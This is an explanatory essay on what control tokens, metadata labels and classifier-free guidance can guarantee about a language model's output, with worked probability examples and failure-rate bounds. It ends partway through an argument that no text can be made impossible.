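# What control tokens and side inputs guarantee about generated text

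## What are control tokens and side inputs, and what would count as a guarantee?

Many text generators accept an extra input meant to set some property of the output, such as its politeness, language or length. An English-to-German translator, for example, has to choose between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie* for "you", and the English sentence often doesn't show which one fits. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, built a system that lets the user choose. When the user picks "polite", the software adds a special token to the end of the English sentence, and the network generates the German from both.

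Someone who turns that switch on before translating a film's subtitles will want to know whether every line will be polite. When Sennrich and colleagues translated 2,000 English sentences containing "you" with the polite token in place, 64 of the translations came out informal. Whether the switch worked depends on what guarantee came with it, and the possible guarantees differ a great deal.

The added token is a *control token*, a token in the input that signals a wanted property of the output. Researchers also call such tokens control codes, tags or side constraints.

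### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (90,000 entries in the politeness system). At each step the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, in light of the tokens so far. The probability of a complete text is the product of these, by the chain rule:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

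Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A translation model also conditions each step on the source sentence, and a control token enters the same way. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, write it as a code $c$ that joins the conditions at every step:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

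So $c$ affects the text only by raising some next-token probabilities and lowering others. Take "Call me back", which is *Ruf mich zurück* in familiar German and *Rufen Sie mich zurück* in polite German. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without a control token the model gives *Ruf* a probability of 0.80 as the first word and *Rufen* 0.15. With the polite token, *Rufen* rises to 0.96 and *Ruf* drops to 0.03. If *Sie* then follows with probability 0.99 and the last two words with 0.98 each, the polite sentence has probability 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.91. The model can still produce the familiar sentence, with a probability of around 3%.

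*Decoding* turns a model's token probabilities into text, and there are many ways to do it. The simplest is to draw each token at random according to its probability. Yoshida (2023) notes in *Making the Most of your Model* that this tends to produce poor text, so practitioners usually restrict the draw, for instance to the 40 most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search looks for a complete text with a high overall probability.

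The choice of decoding procedure affects compliance. Under plain random sampling, a thousand translations of "Call me back" would include about thirty familiar ones, while greedy decoding would produce none. But if the model favours *du* so strongly for another sentence that the familiar form remains the most probable even with the polite token present, greedy decoding will get that sentence wrong every time. Any guarantee about a control token must therefore specify both the model and the decoding procedure.

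### The forms a side input can take

A control token is one kind of *side input*, meaning any conditioning signal other than the text the model is continuing or translating. Tokens are popular because they need no change to the network. The politeness token goes after the source text. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) put a token before the source text to name the target language, which let one model translate between many languages.

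A metadata field works much like a token. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages with the site's domain name written above each page. At generation time, the user can put a real or invented domain name before the prompt. One of the names they tried was for a fact-quiz site they had made up. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) lists quality scores and topic or format labels as other metadata that can be used in the same position.

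Some side inputs never appear as text. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and a designer can attach extra numbers to each one. *Massively Multilingual Neural Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2017) mentions a character-level language model of this type, which receives a vector representing the language along with its input. Another kind is a learned prefix, a short run of vectors placed before the input. Training sets their values directly, so they need not correspond to any word. A side input can also have its own encoder, a separate part of the network that reads it. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier translator with a different encoder for each source language, which had to be trained on the same sentences in several languages.

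The software around a chat model wraps each message in markers that show whether it comes from the operator, the user or the model. The software often passes a setting such as "no thinking" to the model as similar text or tokens.

A request in the prompt ("use the polite form, please") occupies the same place in the formula as $c$. Most control tokens differ from such a request in where their meaning comes from. The politeness token meant nothing until the system had trained on sentence pairs that included it. This is *conditional training*, the method used to teach the language model CTRL its codes for style and content.

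### Attributes, checkers and match rates

An *attribute* is the property that a side input is meant to set. A *checker* is the rule, program, classifier or person that decides whether an output has that attribute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) defines an attribute as the set of all texts that a verifier accepts. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1, which suits matters of degree such as toxicity but requires someone to choose a cut-off. The *match rate* is the share of outputs in which the checker finds the requested attribute.

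In the politeness study, the checker used rules for German pronouns and verb forms to sort sentences into polite, informal and neutral. With the polite token on, 1,728 of the 2,000 translations were polite, 208 were neutral and 64 were informal. The match rate is 86% if a sentence must contain a polite form to pass, and 97% if a sentence that addresses nobody also passes. Both readings are fair, and the gap between them is bigger than many of the improvements researchers report for new control methods.

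The rules also measure something narrower than politeness. *Halten Sie den Mund!* ("Shut your mouth!") would pass because it has the polite pronoun. Sennrich and colleagues also used the same rules to label the training data and to score the results, so the system could learn a mistake in the rules and be scored as correct for it. These limitations are not unique to their study. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes strict bounds on what a model will output. It accepts as a checker anything from a string match to a second language model, provided the checker always returns the same verdict on the same text. The paper states that its guarantees hold relative to whichever checker the user has fixed.

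### Soft and hard constraints

Gârbacea and Mei distinguish a *condition*, a statement one can test on the input, from a *constraint*, a statement one can test on the output. A control token is a condition that people use in the hope of meeting a constraint. When the software has added a polite token, the condition "the polite token is present" is certainly true, but the constraint "the German is polite" may still be false.

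That makes it a *soft constraint*, meaning that it raises the probability of compliant outputs without excluding the rest. Sennrich and colleagues use the same term and report that strong cues in the source sentence occasionally outweigh the token. Gârbacea and Mei (2020) write in *Neural Language Generation* that conditional models in general place no hard constraints on their output. A *hard constraint* is a rule that the decoding procedure enforces by making non-compliant outputs impossible, usually with a token mask, which sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero.

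*A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (Pascual, Egressy and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that moves from soft to hard control to make certain keywords appear in a story. At each step, it adds a bonus to every word's score in proportion to how close the word is in meaning to a missing keyword, and the bonus grows as the story goes on. While the bonus is finite, it only makes the keyword more likely. Once there is only just enough room left for the missing keywords, the bonus becomes infinite, and the decoder has to write them.

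"Soft" and "hard" have other meanings in this literature. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), hard control concerns content and soft control concerns attributes such as sentiment or style. A prompt in *IFDECORATOR* (2025) calls a requirement hard if a script can check it and soft if checking it takes human judgement. By that definition, a 100-word limit is hard even if it is only requested in the prompt. The enforcement sense is the useful one for guarantees, because a guarantee depends on whether the system can produce a failure, not on how easily someone can detect it.

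### Four claims about control

A *guarantee* is a statement about outputs that holds under stated conditions, either for every output or with a stated bound on the chance of failure. Someone who says that an input controls an attribute could mean any of the following.

1. **The absolute claim.** For every input, every output that the system can produce has the attribute.
2. **The per-input claim.** For each input separately, the probability of a non-compliant output is at most some stated number, say 5%.
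3. **The average claim.** Over a stated set of inputs, at least a stated share of outputs complies.
4. **The comparative claim.** Over the same inputs, outputs comply more often with the side input than without it.

(Control theory has its own definitions, which Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, carry over to generative models; there "controllable" means that the target outputs are within reach from every starting point.)

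Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the absolute claim a compact form. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts the text $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then the system must satisfy

$$p(y) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; b(y) = 1$$

The informal *Ruf mich zurück*, with a probability of 3%, breaks this guarantee, and it would still do so at one in a billion. On its own, the guarantee is also easy to satisfy, since a "translator" that answers every request with the same polite German sentence would meet it. Kim and colleagues therefore also ask that the system stay as close as possible to the original model.

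The per-input claim tolerates rare failures, but high compliance on one input can't offset frequent failures on another. Wadhwa and colleagues show how to establish it for a particular prompt. Their program follows the model's possible responses token by token, most likely first, and multiplies probabilities along each path by the chain rule. It keeps running totals of the probability of responses the checker has accepted, responses it has rejected, and paths still unfinished. If these totals are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, the true probability of compliance is between 0.90 and 0.96, however the unfinished paths end. The result covers only that prompt, under plain random sampling. To make a claim about a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues have to sample from it, which makes the conclusion statistical.

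Published match rates are evidence about the average claim. They are measured on a test set, so applying them to future outputs requires assuming that future inputs will resemble that set. Even then, an average can hide poor results on some kinds of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) reports a milder version in simulated language-model prompts. The goal was to produce sets of sampled answers that contain a correct one 90% of the time, but a single cut-off for all prompts fell short of that rate on the hard ones and exceeded it on the easy ones.

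The comparative claim is the weakest in practice and the easiest to establish. Of the 2,000 German translations, 351 were polite without a token and 1,728 were polite with the polite token, so the token clearly has an effect.

The comparative claim doesn't strictly follow from the others. If a translator's output is already polite 99% of the time, a token that lowers the rate to 98% still meets an average target of 95%, even though it makes the output polite less often.

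In this example, which uses invented numbers, a translation service handles business letters (90% of its sentences) and chat messages between friends (10%). The percentages below are the chance that a sentence comes out polite, which is the same for every sentence of a given kind. The service sets its failure limit at 5%.

| System | Letters | Chats | Average | Strongest claim it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
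| No control token | 60% | 5% | 54.5% | none |
| Weak token | 80% | 20% | 74% | comparative |
| Uneven token | 100% | 65% | 96.5% | average |
| Steady token | 96% | 96% | 96% | per-input |
| Enforced rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | absolute |

The uneven token has a better average than the steady one, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard. But it fails on more than a third of the chat messages, so a customer who translates only chats would see a success rate far below the advertised 96.5%.

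The steady token still can't give the film's translator what they wanted. If a scene has 50 lines, each with a 96% chance of being polite, and failures are independent, the chance that all 50 are polite is 0.96^50, or about 13%. To be 95% sure that every line is polite, the translator would need a failure rate of about one line in a thousand.

A limit on the average failure rate also limits the failure rate within a group, but the smaller the group, the stricter the average has to be. Barber and colleagues prove this in a simple lemma about predictions, and the same arithmetic applies here. If a system fails on at most 0.5% of all inputs, then no group that makes up a tenth of the inputs can have a failure rate above 5%, even if every failure falls inside that group. For a single sentence that makes up one ten-thousandth of the inputs, the same 5% limit would require an overall failure rate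 of at most 0.0005%.

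## How does a control token come to affect the text?

Before training, the embedding of a new control token is typically a list of random numbers. Conditional training gives the token a meaning in four steps.

1. Someone labels each training text with the attribute, using a rule, a classifier or information that came with the text, such as a star rating.
2. The software attaches the label to the text, usually at the front.
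3. The network trains to predict the text, with the label among its inputs.
4. At generation time, the user picks a label and the network continues from it.

In training, a label such as "polite" or "good text" describes text that a person has already written. At generation time there is no text yet, and the user relies on the network to continue as if the label were true.

Step 3 uses the ordinary loss of language modelling. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe a language model that always has a control code $c$ in its input. With the sum over positions written out, its loss is

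$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

where $k$ runs over the training texts, $i$ over the positions in each text, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. If the next word of a polite sentence is *Rufen* and the network gave it a probability of 0.15, that word adds 1.90 to the loss. At a probability of 0.96 it adds only 0.04. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the total down, so the polite token comes to raise *Rufen* because sentences with that token often continued that way.

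Every term in this sum concerns a text from the training set. The network generates no text during this training, so the loss contains no penalty for producing an informal sentence under a polite token. The loss can even be lower for a network that sometimes produces one than for a network that is always polite. Suppose that, through labelling errors, 3% of the sentences marked polite are really informal. If nothing else in the input distinguishes the mislabelled sentences, the loss is lowest when the network assigns informal sentences a total probability of 3% under the polite token.

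### What the politeness labels taught

Sennrich and colleagues took their labels from the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. A parser analysed the grammar of each sentence, and rules then labelled it informal if it had a familiar pronoun or an imperative verb, polite if it had a polite pronoun, and neutral if it had none of these.

*Sie* was hard to classify as the first word of a sentence, because German capitalises it there whether it means "you" or "they". The rules labelled such a sentence polite if the English sentence contained "you" or "your". This was the least reliable rule, so a sentence that matched both classes was labelled informal. In total, 0.48 million sentences were labelled polite and 1.09 million informal, which left about 4 million neutral.

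The software didn't simply attach these labels. It gave each polite or informal sentence its token with probability 0.5, and it gave each neutral sentence a random token with the same probability. If the two tokens were equally likely for neutral sentences, one pass through the data looked roughly like this, in millions of sentences:

| German sentence | Polite token | Informal token | No token |
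|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informal | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

The token gets its meaning because the polite column contains no informal sentences, apart from labelling errors. The right-hand column provides the network's only training in inferring the form of address from the English alone, which keeps the system usable when nobody sets a token.

The random tokens on neutral sentences keep the network from learning that a polite token always calls for a polite form. Without them, every training sentence with a polite token would have contained a polite form, and the network could have learned to put *Sie* into a translation of "It is raining". About four in five sentences with the polite token addressed nobody, so the token came to mean "if this sentence addresses someone, it does so politely", and a user can leave it on for a whole film.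 This seems to have worked, since in a random sample of 2,000 subtitles the polite token changed the number of neutral translations only from 1,385 to 1,386.

Using the same probability for every class also matters, because if neutral sentences had received tokens less often, the presence of a token would have hinted that the sentence addressed someone. The software also randomly chose again which sentences received tokens on each of the roughly nine training passes, so most sentences appeared both with and without one.

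### CTRL and its codes

The politeness system used a parser to assign its two tokens. Keskar and colleagues wanted many more codes without annotating anything, so they used information that already came with the text. Their model had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 GB of text. Text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit) had codes for its source. Reviews also carried their star ratings, and pages from a large web collection began with their URLs.

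The software cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for the text's source at the start of each one, so this code was always close to the text it described, even in the middle of a long book. Other codes stayed where they occurred, often at the start of a document.

Keskar and colleagues wrote that the codes "govern style, content, and task-specific behavior", that they let users specify details such as dates and the relationships between entities, and that adding more codes increasingly constrains generation. They supported these claims with sample texts but did not report how often the text matched its codes. After the words "A knife", the horror code produced a passage with a scream and a spider, and the reviews code produced a four-star review of a kitchen tool. A one-star code produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

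Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN web address about a US president meeting the British prime minister and changed only the year. The generated text mentioned Obama and Cameron for 2014, Trump and May for 2018, and Bush and Tony Blair for 2007. But the 2007 text was dated 20 September, and Blair had left office that June. The address made the text more like typical news pages from around 2007, but didn't ensure that it was accurate for its date.

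### The label as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a label can move a text. The probability that a text $x$ and a label $c$ occur together can be written as $p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$ or as $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $p(c)$ gives

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". We can leave out $p(c)$ because it is the same for every candidate text and only scales the results to add up to 1. The first factor, $p(x)$, is how likely the text was without the label. The second is how often such a text carries the label in the training data.

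Suppose that 95% of product reviews with a hostile opening, such as "I hated this blender from the day it arrived", stay negative and 5% turn positive (all the numbers here are invented). Of the reviews that turn positive, 60% have a "five stars" label. So do 2% of the negative ones, because some reviewers are sarcastic and some click the wrong star.

| Continuation | Without the label | How often it carries the label | Product | With the label |
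|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 39% |
| Positive | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 61% |

The label raises the probability of a positive continuation from 5% to about 61%. The output is still negative about 39% of the time, even though the model has learned the data perfectly.

The label is 30 times as common with positive continuations as with negative ones, so it multiplies the odds of a positive continuation by 30. The hostile opening set those odds at 1 to 19, and the label raises them to 30 to 19. After a friendly opening with odds of 9 to 1, the same label would raise them to 270 to 1, or 99.6% positive. A label of fixed strength can therefore look almost perfect on some inputs and poor on others. To reach 99% after the hostile opening, the label would have to be about 1,900 times as common with positive continuations, which means that no more than about one negative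 review in 3,000 could carry it.

Keskar and colleagues also used CTRL in reverse, to rank the sources a given sentence might have come from. They applied $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$ and assumed that all sources were equally likely beforehand. For "Global warming is a lie." the top two sources were a forum for unpopular opinions and one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top two were a forum for simple explanations and one for science, so a very small change to a text can change which codes the model associates with it.

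### When the text already gives the label away

A network learns what a label means only if the label helps it predict the text. If a review begins "Five stars from me!", a five-star label in front of it adds almost nothing, since the network can get the same information from the text.

*Conditional mutual information* is the average amount by which learning the label reduces uncertainty about what comes next, given the preceding text. In the blender example, the uncertainty about whether the review turns positive is 0.29 bits before one knows if it has five stars and 0.19 bits afterwards, so the label adds about 0.1 bits of information. It adds none when the text already reveals the label.

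Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, connect this quantity to the training loss. Let $C$ be the preceding text, $Y$ the continuation and $F$ the label. The lowest average loss a model can reach without the label is the uncertainty $H(Y \mid C)$, and with the label it is $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

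If a control token adds no information about the next token beyond what the preceding text provides, a network that ignores the control token can reach the same loss as one that uses it, so training does not favor using it. This becomes a problem when a user sets a control token that contradicts the text. The two always agreed in the training data, so the loss did not determine which one the network should follow.

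A model without a label input has to infer the label from context. Castillo and colleagues describe its prediction as a mixture, in which each possible label $f$ counts in proportion to its probability given the text so far:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{f} p(f \mid x_{<i}) \cdot p(x_i \mid f, x_{<i})$$

If the training data came from Wikipedia and Reddit, the model implicitly estimates which of the two it is continuing, and a few chatty sentences can shift that estimate towards Reddit. Whoever writes the context therefore controls the estimate. Supplying $f$ as an input removes the first factor, but the context still influences the text through $x_{<i}$ in the second factor, which is why the hostile opening still had an effect in the blender example.

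They address this by making the labels more useful to the network during training. They label segments of about 256 tokens, so the labels change within a document. The labels are drawn from 844 groups of features that software detects in each segment. They also splice the training documents so that the preceding text predicts what follows less well and the network has to rely more on the labels.

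### Metadata in pretraining

Some developers now attach labels to a language model's general training data, partly in the hope that it will learn faster. Gao and colleagues put the site's domain name above each web page for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the last 10%. They computed the loss only on the page itself. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

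The plain text at the end of training was essential. A model trained only on pages with domain names averaged 50.3 on tests without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the standard way. A network trained only on labeled text comes to depend on the label, and the politeness system would have done the same if every training sentence had carried a token.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string and got the same average score, 56.7. To speed up training, the label only had to show which pages belonged together. For steering, users also need to understand the labels, because they couldn't choose between random strings without a key. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the prompt and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

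Later studies disagree about which labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that full web addresses did, while quality scores and labels for topic and format didn't. It also reports a failure to reproduce Gao and colleagues' gains, possibly because the data, models and test software differed. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the quality scores had been too coarse. Scores rounded to three levels didn't help, but two-digit scores let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match the result of standard training on 100 billion. Detailed topic descriptions written by a language model also helped.

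How fine the labels are can't fully explain the results, though. The topic and format labels that failed to help came in 576 combinations, far more than there are two-digit quality scores. A model with both web addresses and fine quality scores also ended up no better than one with neither. The final differences are small too, with average test scores of 47.7 for web addresses, 47.3 for fine quality scores and 46.7 for standard training. Fan and colleagues write that they still don't clearly understand why metadata works.

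They found one reason to distrust the training loss as a sign of success. Web addresses lowered the loss faster than any other label, which they attributed to copying. The end of an address often summarises the page, so the network can take words straight from it. Such a label has high mutual information with the text, but part of what the network learns from it is just to repeat the label.

Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text. The network then has to predict the label, which sped up training in some cases. But the label comes too late to affect the text, so the network learns to recognise the attribute but not to produce it on request.

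Training with labels can also do harm when the user later leaves them out. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this in artificial languages where they knew what each label meant. Five binary choices determined the grammar of each text, giving 32 possible grammars, and the labels revealed none, some or all of those choices. Half of the training texts had their labels hidden. The models were then tested on completing a text grammatically from its first few tokens, without labels.

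After five tokens, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, one trained with three of the five labels succeeded 7% of the time, and one trained with all five never succeeded. After 25 tokens, the model trained without labels had the lowest success rate, at 82%, compared with 88% for the model trained with three labels and 83% for the one trained with all five.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of mixture as above. To continue an unlabelled text, a model must infer the label and then write a continuation that fits it. Training with labels gives the model good practice at writing the continuation, but less at inferring the label. A long prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the benefit of that training shows. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports the same pattern on real web pages, where the model trained with web addresses was clearly better only when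 the prompt included five worked examples.

Developers have used the technique in large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes prefixing each training text with a readable string that lists the text's content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss covered both the string and the text, so the model also learned how common each kind of label was. After that, the loss covered only the text, because the developers assumed that the model had learned to use the string and that further practice at predicting it would be wasted.

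### Turning a label up

If a label's effect is too weak, the decoder can exaggerate it. *Classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, runs the model twice at each step, once with the label and once without, and enlarges the difference. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. They start from the Bayes formula and raise the label's factor to a power $\gamma$, the guidance strength:

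$$\hat{p}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

This seems to require a classifier to supply $p(c \mid x)$. But by Bayes' rule that quantity is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, and the language model can compute both parts. For each candidate token, the decoder therefore uses the score

$$\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) - \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big]$$

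With a guidance strength of 0, the label has no effect, and a strength of 1 gives ordinary conditional generation. In the blender example, if we treat the continuation as a single choice, the label alone multiplies the odds of a positive review by 30, and guidance of strength $\gamma$ changes that factor to $30^{\gamma}$. The share of positive reviews rises from 61% at a strength of 1 to 90% at 1.5, 98% at 2 and 99.9% at 3. Guidance is still a soft constraint because the share never reaches 100%.

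The second run nearly doubles the computation. The model also has to work properly without the label, which is another reason to leave some training texts unlabelled. An ordinary prompt can replace the label, since any language model can run without the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues mostly used guidance this way.

Training on labels seems to make guidance work better. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes a test in which GPT-4o scored continuations of 50 health prompts out of 10. With a health label and a guidance strength of 1.5, the score of a model trained on such labels rose from 8.0 to 9.1, while that of a standard model stayed at about 7.7. But on history prompts with a top quality score as the label, the standard model did better under guidance, at 7.0 against 6.5.

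High guidance strengths damage other qualities of the text. When Sanchez and colleagues applied guidance to arithmetic problems, low strengths produced more correct answers and more answers in a valid format. At high strengths the format stayed valid but accuracy fell. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, a model given a label for fashion blogs had to explain why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At a strength of 1 it gave a sensible reason and then drifted to Roman clothing. At 2 the reason was "his taste in makeup", and at 4 it was that he had worn too much jewellery, though a topic checker would have passed both answers.

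*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a safeguard against this. Before applying guidance, the decoder finds the most likely next token under the normal prompt and blocks every token whose probability is below a set fraction of that token's. If the fraction is a tenth and the top token has a probability of 0.5, any token with a probability under 0.05 is blocked. This token mask is a hard constraint, but it enforces only plausibility. If every token that would begin a compliant answer falls below the cut-off, the mask removes all of them, and guidance can't restore them at any strength.

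## What does training promise about a single output?

Conditional training brings a model's probabilities close to those in its training data. If nearly all the training texts labeled "polite" are polite, a model that matches them closely can't produce impolite text very often when given that label. How often it can depends on the share of those training texts that are impolite and on how far the model's probabilities are from the data's.

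### From training loss to a failure rate

For a single label $c$, let $d(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ among the training texts with that label, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the trained model generates $x$ when given $c$.

- $e$ is the share of training texts under $c$ that lack the attribute, such as informal sentences that someone labelled polite by mistake.
- $f$ is the model's failure rate, meaning the total probability that it gives to texts without the attribute. Plain random sampling fails this often.
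- $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model:

$$K = \sum_x d(x)\,\ln\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}$$

$K$ is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as the model gives too little probability to texts that occur in the data. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. The model's average loss on a text equals the uncertainty in the data plus $K$, so $K$ is the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

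These quantities obey

$$f \le e + \sqrt{K/2}$$

This applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses it the same way, to limit how well any pass-or-fail checker can tell a language model's output from its training data. The proof takes three steps.

1. Replace each text by the checker's verdict on it, pass or fail. Throwing away detail can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the verdicts is at most $K$:

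$$e\ln\frac{e}{f} + (1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{1-f} \;\le\; K$$

2. Hold $e$ fixed and let $f$ rise from $e$. The left side starts at zero, and its slope is $(f-e)/\big(f(1-f)\big)$. Since $f(1-f)$ is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least $4(f-e)$, and the left side therefore reaches at least $2(f-e)^2$.
3. So $2(f-e)^2 \le K$, and solving for $f$ gives the bound. If $f$ is below $e$, the bound holds anyway.

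Suppose the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token and the texts are 200 tokens long. The divergences at successive steps add up, so $K = 0.2$ and $\sqrt{K/2}$ is about 0.316. If 2% of the training texts lack the attribute, the failure rate is at most about 34%. Keeping the square-root term to one percentage point would require $K$ to be at most 0.0002, or a millionth of a nat per token.

The inequality in step 1 is tighter than the final formula. Solving it numerically for $e = 2\%$ gives the last column of this table:

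| Divergence per token | $K$ over 200 tokens | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | none (above 100%) | 88% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 34% | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 12% | 6.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 3% | 2.3% |

The bounds in the last column are the tightest that $e$ and $K$ alone can give. A model could make every failing text 12 times as likely as it is in the data, and make every passing text less likely to compensate. Its divergence would be 0.2, and it would fail 24% of the time. Another model trained on the same data, with no larger a divergence, could fail less than once in a million outputs. So the bound limits a real model's failure rate but doesn't predict it.

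Clean labels help a lot. If every training text has the attribute, the inequality in step 1 reduces to $f \le 1 - \exp(-K)$, which also follows from a theorem by Kim and colleagues. At $K = 0.2$ the limit is 18%. A limit of 1% requires a $K$ of about 0.01, which is 50 times larger than the $K$ needed with Pinsker's inequality.

### How large the divergence is in practice

Even 0.001 nats per token is very little. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the losses of the company's base models on a fixed set of text. The losses are given as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) equates with the average loss per token, here in nats. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

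If one model reaches a loss of 0.76, the uncertainty in the data is at most 0.76, and GPT-4's divergence on this text must be at least 0.15 nats per token. Over 200 tokens that is at least 30 nats, and the bound then rules out nothing. The test text came from OpenAI's own code and had no attribute labels, so the figure indicates only the scale of the problem. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss falls by 0.001 nats in a little over two days.

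The bound requires an upper limit on a model's divergence, which published losses don't provide. Those losses include the uncertainty in the data, which nobody knows exactly, so comparing two models gives only a lower limit on the worse one's divergence.

$K$ also counts every mismatch between the model and the data, whether or not it affects the attribute. Using "however" too rarely raises a translation model's divergence, even if its output is always polite. This is the main reason a model can have a large $K$ and still produce text that matches its labels.

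Cao and Vempala prove a second result that doesn't require knowing $K$. It applies to a chosen window of $k$ tokens, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a maximum size for the checker. A network is trained to the lowest loss possible for its size, and then a slightly larger network is trained the same way. If the larger one improves the loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$ per token, no checker within the size limit that examines $k$ tokens at a time can distinguish the smaller network's continuations from the real ones by more than $\epsilon$. For a checker that looks for informal German, this means the smaller network's rate of informal passages is within $\epsilon$ of the rate in the data.

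The proof uses a checker to improve the model. If a checker rejected the network's continuations more often than real ones, making the rejected continuations less likely would lower the loss. A slightly larger network could make that correction. So if a larger network hardly lowers the loss, no such checker exists. The network size needed doesn't depend on the document's length, although a longer document has more windows in which the network can fail.

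The theorem explains why lowering the loss tends to produce text with the right properties, but it would be hard to use as a certificate. For a tolerance of one percentage point and a window of 200 tokens, the loss would have to level off to within about a ten-millionth of a nat per token. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one used in current language models, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size. The proof's limit on the network's running time also grows exponentially with the length of the window.

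### Rare pairs of label and prompt

When the input includes a prompt or a source sentence as well as a label, $K$ is an average over the pairs of label and prompt in the training data. A pair $u$ that makes up a share $w_u$ of the data has its own divergence $K_u$, and

$$K = \sum_u w_u K_u$$

So $K_u$ can be as large as $K/w_u$. If $K$ is 0.0002, which is very demanding, and a pair accounts for one training input in 10,000, that pair's divergence could still be 2 nats. The model could then fail on that pair up to 86% of the time, even with perfectly clean labels. If a pair never occurred in training, its weight is zero and the bound doesn't limit how often the model fails on it.

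People often set a control token when the prompt alone would lead to a different kind of text, such as a five-star label on a review with a hostile opening. Few reviewers write that way, so the training data contain little evidence of how such a review should continue, and a poor continuation adds almost nothing to the average loss. The network often generalises well to such pairs anyway, but a low training loss doesn't guarantee this.

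### Why every text remains possible

A bound on the failure rate cannot show that failures are impossible, and no amount of training can make them impossible in a standard network. The argument has four premises.

1. At each step the network computes a score $s_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and every score is a finite number.
2. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score, after dividing it by a positive number $T$ called the temperature, and then divides by the total:

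$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability.

3. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.
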